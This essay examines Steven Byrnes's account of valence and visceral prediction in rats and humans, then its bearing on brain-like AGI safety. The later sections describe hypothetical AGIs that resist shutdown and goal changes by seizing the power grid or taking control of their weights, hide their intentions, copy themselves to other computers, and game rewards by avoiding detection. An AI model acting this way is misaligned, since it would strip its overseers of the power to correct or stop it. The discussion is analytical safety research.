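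### A watermelon in Sicily

Dickinson describes a holiday in Sicily when he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt fine until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit. Then he began to feel sick, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. In Byrnes's reading, the vomiting had trained the nausea forecast, which responded only at close range, while the valence guess for watermelon was still positive. Gagging then corrected the valence guess, so after that Dickinson would not have set off to find watermelon.

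In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was too simple. After the gagging, the thought of eating watermelon would have made Dickinson's stomach churn as well as seeming a bad idea, even far from the stalls, so he would have had a visceral reaction to something distant. Byrnes offers two possible explanations. The brain may have several nausea assessors that differ in sensitivity, and one may have trained another when Dickinson gagged. Or the first bout of sickness may have attached nausea only to signals that imagination cannot produce, such as smells that go straight from the nose toward the amygdala, and the gagging may then have attached it to signals that imagination can produce. Byrnes still thinks the valence guess reaches further than the other forecasts, but he no longer thinks those forecasts all stop at a few seconds in humans.

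Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another explanation for such cases. An animal's idea of a food may become less detailed with experience, until it is just something juicy and pleasant. Someone averse to the exact taste of watermelon would then still find the vaguer idea attractive until the next mouthful. We can't tell which explanation is right from one man's recollection.

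The nausea case needs a visceral prediction that spans a week, and the rat experiments give no reason to expect one. Byrnes relies on a difference between rats and humans, for which his evidence is mostly introspection. His model also allows a simpler explanation. Any adult has felt sick near food many times, so the valence guess could have learned that nausea and cake are a bad combination. That would make the phone call unpleasant without a forecast of eating. Telling the two explanations apart would require a bodily state the person had never been in before, like the one the drugs produced in the salt-starved rats.

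### Two challenges to the account

Dickinson and Nicholas's 1983 experiment looks at first like a counterexample. It extended Krieckhaus and Wolf's 1968 work, in which rats pressed a lever for salt water and then had to walk over to drink it. When the experimenters made them short of salt, the rats immediately pressed the lever more, although the walk should have been long enough for the forecast of salt to fade.

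In Byrnes's simplified description of the 1983 version, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others it was the reverse. Both doors opened equally often. The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and made the rats short of salt. The two groups pressed the lever equally often, even though it had never brought salt water for one group. How much they pressed depended on the salt shortage and on how much salt water they had tasted in training.

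Byrnes concludes that the rats had linked salt with the cage rather than the lever. Being in the cage set off a weak forecast of salt, the Steering Subsystem raised valence, and this encouraged whatever the rat was considering, which was sometimes pressing the lever. That explains why the groups did not differ. But by the same reasoning, a cage where rats had often received a sweet drink should encourage them less once they are no longer thirsty. Lopez and colleagues' rats kept pressing at the old rate unless they had tried the drink while not thirsty. Byrnes could say that salt is a special case, since he expects some visceral predictions to spread further than others, but he has no independent measure of how far each one spreads.

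Byrnes raises a rival explanation for the salt experiment too. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their feed probably tasted faintly salty. Their valence guess could have learned that salty things are good during a shortage, and then generalised to the lever. Something similar came up in the thirst experiments. Shipley and Colwill (1996) found that rats favoured sugar-water as soon as they were thirsty, without incentive learning, but their solution was weaker than Dickinson and Balleine's. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs, and suggested that weak sugar-water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty.

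This explanation seems less likely for salt. Laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). And if rats don't apply what they know about water to strong sugar-water, they probably don't apply what they know about faintly salty feed to a liquid they had only ever found disgusting. Byrnes also prefers his original explanation but thinks the rival explanation is worth checking.

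Dayan and Berridge mention a finding by Wirsig and Grill (1982) that rats without a neocortex can still change their response to a learned signal when they become short of salt. This fits Byrnes's view that the crucial circuit is innate and lies below the cortex. It also means that the brain can forecast salt without a cortical thought as input, so at least some assessors must be able to use simpler inputs.

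### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

Psychologists usually explain these experiments by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a signal comes before an event, whatever the animal does. In instrumental learning, it learns what its own actions bring about. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, argue that bodily needs directly change how strongly a Pavlovian signal attracts an animal, even in a state the animal has never been in. But they argue that an animal learns how much the result of an action is worth in a given state only by experiencing that result in that state.

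On this account, the salt lever attracted the rats immediately because it was a Pavlovian signal, whereas pressing a lever for sugar-water was instrumental. Opening the flap was also instrumental, but it happened so close to the food that Pavlovian signals could affect it. The account predates Byrnes's and explains the main results about as well.

It says less about how a signal for something disgusting can become attractive. Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for the pull of a signal:

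pull now = *r* + log κ + γ × value of what comes next.

Here *r* is the value learned from past experience, κ represents the current state of the body and brain, and γ discounts later events. In a familiar state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and only the learned values count. If *r* is −3 and there are no later events to include, a κ of 150 adds about 5 and makes the pull about +2. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped devise the formula, acknowledge that it describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. They argue that the lever must have evoked the outcome's identity, its saltiness, and not just a stored value. In Byrnes's model, the visceral prediction represents the saltiness and the innate circuit supplies its current value.

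Byrnes accepts that Pavlovian learning mostly involves visceral predictions and instrumental learning mostly involves the valence guess, but he thinks the distinction matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. A plan to press a lever is a thought, just like hearing a sound, and any assessor can learn from it. A rat that has never mated can think of mating, and its visceral predictions can give that idea a high enough valence for the rat to act on it, so a voluntary action does not always need a learned value. He thinks visceral predictions are weakly linked to distant results only because they don't reach that far, which may be less true of monkeys and humans.

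An experiment could separate the two accounts. Suppose pushing a single lever to the left squirts salt water straight into a rat's mouth, and pushing it to the right squirts plain water. The sight of the lever is paired equally with both drinks, so a Pavlovian response to it wouldn't favor either direction. If Byrnes is right, rats in their first salt shortage should push left from the start, because the thought of pushing left triggers a prediction of salt.

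Byrnes finds experiments like these "annoyingly indirect" and prefers studies that trace, stimulate or destroy particular neurons. One such study, by Corbit, Muir and Balleine (2001), fits both accounts. They found that damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, stopped Pavlovian signals from boosting rats' actions but left the rats sensitive to changes in a reward's value. Damage to the core had the opposite effects. Byrnes places some of the visceral predictions in the shell, so he would expect roughly this division.

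The evidence on dopamine is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's account. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and Pavlovian signals no longer boosted the rats' actions. Yet according to Dayan and Berridge, rats under such drugs can still learn a food's new value by tasting it. In 2020 Byrnes linked dopamine to the learning that updates predictions of reward. If dopamine trains the valence guess, the drug should also have prevented the rats from learning the food's new value.

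## An AGI in the eater's place

Byrnes hardly mentions AGI in the cake essay. He draws the implications in the eight posts that follow it in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), and in essays and interviews from 2025 and 2026. There he considers a hypothetical brain-like AGI, which would build its own world-model and come to want things through credit assignment, as the cake eater did. But its reward function, the code that determines which outcomes count as good or bad, would come from programmers instead of evolution.

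A small change to that code can have large effects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines training AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, on Reversi. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better and better at winning, but if the programmers swap the two signs, it gets better and better at losing.

A reader of the series pointed out that rewarding an AGI for eating sugar takes only a sugar detector. Rewarding it for increasing human flourishing is much harder, because nobody knows how to find that concept among the millions of unlabelled entries in its world-model. Even the AGI's closest concept may not match its programmers' idea of flourishing, since they learned theirs separately. Because the innate source of the desire for cake is easy to find, the cake example leaves out the part that AGI designers would most need to copy.

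### Credit in the wrong place

Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, the brain credits a surprise to whatever thought is active when it happens. Someone who wins a prize may come to value hard work or lucky underwear, depending on which they were thinking about at the time. But if a stranger punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about a TV show, his attention has to move to the pain before the assessors learn from it. Otherwise he would expect back pain whenever he thought of the show.

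Built-in biases prevent some of these mistakes but cause others. Rats easily learn to associate a sound with a shock and a taste with nausea, but not a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. They link nausea to tastes from a few hours earlier, about how long bad food takes to make an animal ill. One reader said their brother hated mushrooms because he had mistakenly linked them to nausea from carsickness. He had liked them as a child, until he ate some at a restaurant and vomited later that day as the family drove along winding mountain roads.

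An AGI can also come to value the wrong thing because it learned about that thing first, which Byrnes calls “finders keepers”. Suppose an AGI gets a reward of 8 whenever it satisfies a customer, and satisfied customers always click a green button. If the AGI learns about the button first, its valence guess for a click rises to 8. By the time it understands satisfaction, the error is 8 − 8 = 0, so satisfaction gets no credit. The AGI therefore pursues clicks, and nobody will notice until it finds a way to get them from unhappy customers. A better predictor of the reward can still displace the first one, but only after one has occurred without the other.

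A brain can also come to want the steps toward a goal for their own sake. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out without knowing why. He told this story in the original series as evidence that brains don't firmly separate wanting something as a means from wanting it as an end. In January 2026 he deleted the passage because he had decided that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. But in 2023 he had relied on much the same mechanism to explain how an AGI could remember to recharge its battery without working out each time how recharging served its larger purpose. He expected the means to get less valence than the end, but conceded that an AGI reflecting on its life might still choose the means.

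### Loopholes and off switches

Suppose programmers give an AGI negative reward for lying. The code can respond only to lies it detects, so the negative reward is really for getting caught. Byrnes thinks this kind of problem is hard to avoid in any system that searches for clever solutions. An unforeseen loophole can satisfy the code as written just as well as an unforeseen solution.

The most direct loophole would be for the AGI to overwrite its own reward signal, but Byrnes doesn't think it would automatically want to. He has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would produce very intense feelings, the idea leaves him mostly unmoved because reading about a drug doesn't train his Thought Assessors. An AGI could likewise know how to get enormous reward without wanting to do it. If the idea of reward did acquire valence, the AGI would be dangerous, because it would foresee people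 shutting it down to repair the fault and might seize the power grid to stop them.

Researchers now deal with misbehaving agents by turning them off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate it. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an AGI that wants something in the distant future could prepare for its programmers' intervention by hiding its intentions and copying itself to other computers. Not every want leads to this. People care about the future but also about how they act now, and Byrnes thinks an AGI could do the same. An AGI with no wants about the future would not pose this threat, but he thinks it would get little done, and a less careful company would soon overtake its developer.

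The nauseated cake order suggests a way to keep control. Nausea made a long-range plan less attractive at once, without any new learning, and programmers could build an AGI whose wants they could change just as quickly. Suppose its valence is a weighted average of two forecasts, one for satisfying its curiosity and one for pleasing its supervisor. Exploring the company's network scores 9 for curiosity and 1 for the supervisor, and finishing an assigned report scores 2 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, exploring wins:

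exploring = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, report = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8.

If the programmers change the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, exploring falls to 2.6, the report rises to 6.8, and the AGI goes back to work.

A reader wondered whether an AGI would resist having its goals changed, since its assessors would have no experience of such a change, and concluded that it would. A program playing a video game avoids a powerful enemy even if it has never lost to one, because losing conflicts with winning. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with wants about the future would try to take control of the weights. The mechanism could still help early on, while the AGI is too weak to do so.

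Even good wants may not last, because a brain-like AGI keeps learning. Byrnes compares its programmers to parents, who can shape a child's behaviour at home but not after the child has spent years in a distant city. He therefore recommends mostly ignoring the AGI's "childhood" and asking which habits the real world and the reward function will eventually favour. This is in some tension with finders keepers, the idea that an early attachment survives as long as it predicts well. If that idea holds, childhood could matter a great deal for any want that the real world never contradicts.

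### Where a desire for justice comes from

Byrnes holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. If he is right, an AGI will not come to care about people just by becoming intelligent.

His main argument starts by asking why a hunger striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, he asks why the striker cares about that. The answers have to end in something that simply feels good or bad, and he concludes that this feeling must come from an innate drive. The first step is convincing, but the second is too quick. Past learning can make something feel good in itself, as it did with taking out the phone. A person's reasons could end at justice even if its appeal began long ago with a parent's praise, for example. Byrnes's phrase “directly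 or indirectly” allows for this, but makes his conclusion weaker than it first sounds.

Byrnes has three supporting arguments. The first is that MuZero is aimless without a reward, which suggests that learning needs some reward but doesn't show which one. The second is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. This is good evidence that concern for others can have its own innate circuits, though caring for pups is a long way from caring about justice. The third is Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from facts about what is. A cortex that only predicts its sensory input would learn only facts. But the law concerns valid reasoning, and a brain might come to want things without reasoning its way to them.

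Hunger strikers also seem to plan far more for the sake of freedom than for food. Byrnes traces this to a link between thinking about oneself and thinking about how one looks to others. Any plan that involves self-control makes people think about how they look to others, which brings up pride and gives social drives an advantage over hunger.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, published in 2022, suggests that learning could do a lot with simple rewards. Their counterpart to the cake eater is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before, such as reaching for the juice. As the baby's world-model grows, this tendency becomes a “shard”, a learned influence that favours plans for getting juice in situations like those in which the baby was rewarded. In this theory, a person's values are many such shards,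 each active only in some situations.

Like shard theory, Byrnes holds that reward shapes what an agent wants without becoming the thing it wants. But a shard is active only in certain situations, whereas his valence signal rates every thought. An AGI with many shards might end up with some decent values even if its reward function was far from ideal. Byrnes is much less hopeful because he doubts that learning alone can produce concern for other people. He expects an AGI with the wrong reward function to be callously indifferent to them.

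The circuits that would settle the question are largely unknown. Byrnes spent years studying human social instincts and has hypotheses about two of them, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. He says these hypotheses still need much more work, especially data on how the relevant cells connect.

### Planting a desire or growing one

Programmers might avoid the problem by choosing a concept the AGI has already learned and directly giving it high valence. Byrnes proposed this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine the person they find coolest saying that the moon is awesome. An impressionable teenager who heard this might become a moon enthusiast on the spot, attracted to moon posters and trips to the moon and upset by a plot to blow it up. In his plan, programmers would give high valence to “human flourishing” instead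 of the moon.

The AGI would learn from human language and video until it had a concept of human flourishing. Programmers would record which parts of its network became active when someone in a video said "human flourishing", then study those parts to check that they had the right ones. They would set the valence of that concept very high and let the AGI's earlier preferences fade. The AGI would then learn the value of useful steps, such as recharging its battery.

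The programmers might instead pick out the concept of a person saying “human flourishing”. They would need to do this after the AGI understood the idea but before it was able and willing to stop them. As the AGI learned more, the concept might also split into several. An AGI devoted to human flourishing might, for example, prevent people from changing themselves into something it didn't count as human. If the programmers wanted a helpful, correctable AGI, they would have to find that concept by catching the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell sincerity from pretence by watching what it did.

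Byrnes had argued that an AGI would not deliberately deceive itself about flourishing, since it would judge that plan by its current values. One reader compared a shallow concept to a paper moon taped to the ceiling. Someone who thinks the paper is the moon will protect the paper. They will also resist correction, because the real moon is far away and hard to protect, which makes it worse by their present values. The reader gave the example of people who value peace and harmony and so avoid the arguments that would settle a dispute. Byrnes accepted that both people and AGIs can fail in this way. When they do, judging plans by current values protects a mistaken value just as well as a good one.

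Another reader pointed to an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers amplified the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, the company's language model. When asked about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge, and it brought up the bridge in almost every reply. So people can find a concept in a learned network and amplify it. But Claude became preoccupied with the bridge, which is different from making sensible plans for the bridge's benefit.

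*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more hopeful and calls Byrnes's proposal one of the two most specific and practical available. It warns, however, that promising but untested plans give companies an excuse to build AGI at full speed. Byrnes called his plan the least bad one he knew and could not say whether it would lead to a good future. By the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, his main worry was that the planted desire would not survive continuous learning.

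His alternative is to give an AGI something like human social instincts. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that these instincts seem to prove that a reward function need not produce a ruthless agent, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. But people live at human speed among others of roughly equal power, and Byrnes fears that the instincts work only while those conditions hold. They would not hold for an AGI that thinks much faster than people and can copy itself, and he doesn't yet know what such an AGI would do.

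Byrnes now treats the two approaches as points on a spectrum, depending on how much the reward function keeps reshaping the AGI's desires, and says both have severe problems. He wants other researchers to take up reward function design as a field. He estimates that in a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, a few paragraphs cover what the reward should be and the rest covers how to maximise it.

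### Obedient language models

Today's language models seem to be a counterexample. A model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file usually won't delete all the code, although that would technically meet the request. When Byrnes revised the series in January 2026, he added a section arguing that this behavior will not carry over to brain-like AGI.

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitation. In *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, he explains that after its initial training a model outputs exactly what it predicts will come next. If people in the training data usually respond to a request in a sensible way, so does the model. Human imitation is different because a child who hears a word has to work out how to move its own mouth to make that sound, and has to want to. Byrnes thinks imitation makes the models obedient but also limits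 them, since a system that does what people would do has trouble going far beyond what people have done.

A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* disagreed with Byrnes about why language models are obedient. The reader argued that imitation gives a model a range of possible behaviours, and that later reinforcement learning selects among them and is mostly responsible for aligning the model. Byrnes regards that later training as fine-tuning. If the reader is right, reinforcement learning has already helped to make models helpful, which is encouraging. However, these models start from human text, and a brain-like AGI would not have to.

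Byrnes told Liron Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), that he no longer says language models will “plateau”, because they may keep improving in some ways while remaining weak in others. He expected them to struggle more the further they got from their training data. They might come up with a new mathematical concept, he said, but could not keep building on it for months while it existed only in their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

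Since then, AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

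These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that such systems can do little in unfamiliar territory. They don't directly test Byrnes's narrower claim about building on new ideas for months or years without outside help. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proofs also pose a problem for Byrnes's argument about obedience. If the systems found the proofs mainly through imitation, imitation can take an AI much further than he supposed. If they relied mainly on reinforcement learning, he should expect them to be less obedient than earlier models. He similarly told Shapira that anyone who got language models to keep learning as people do would find them less friendly and more ruthless.
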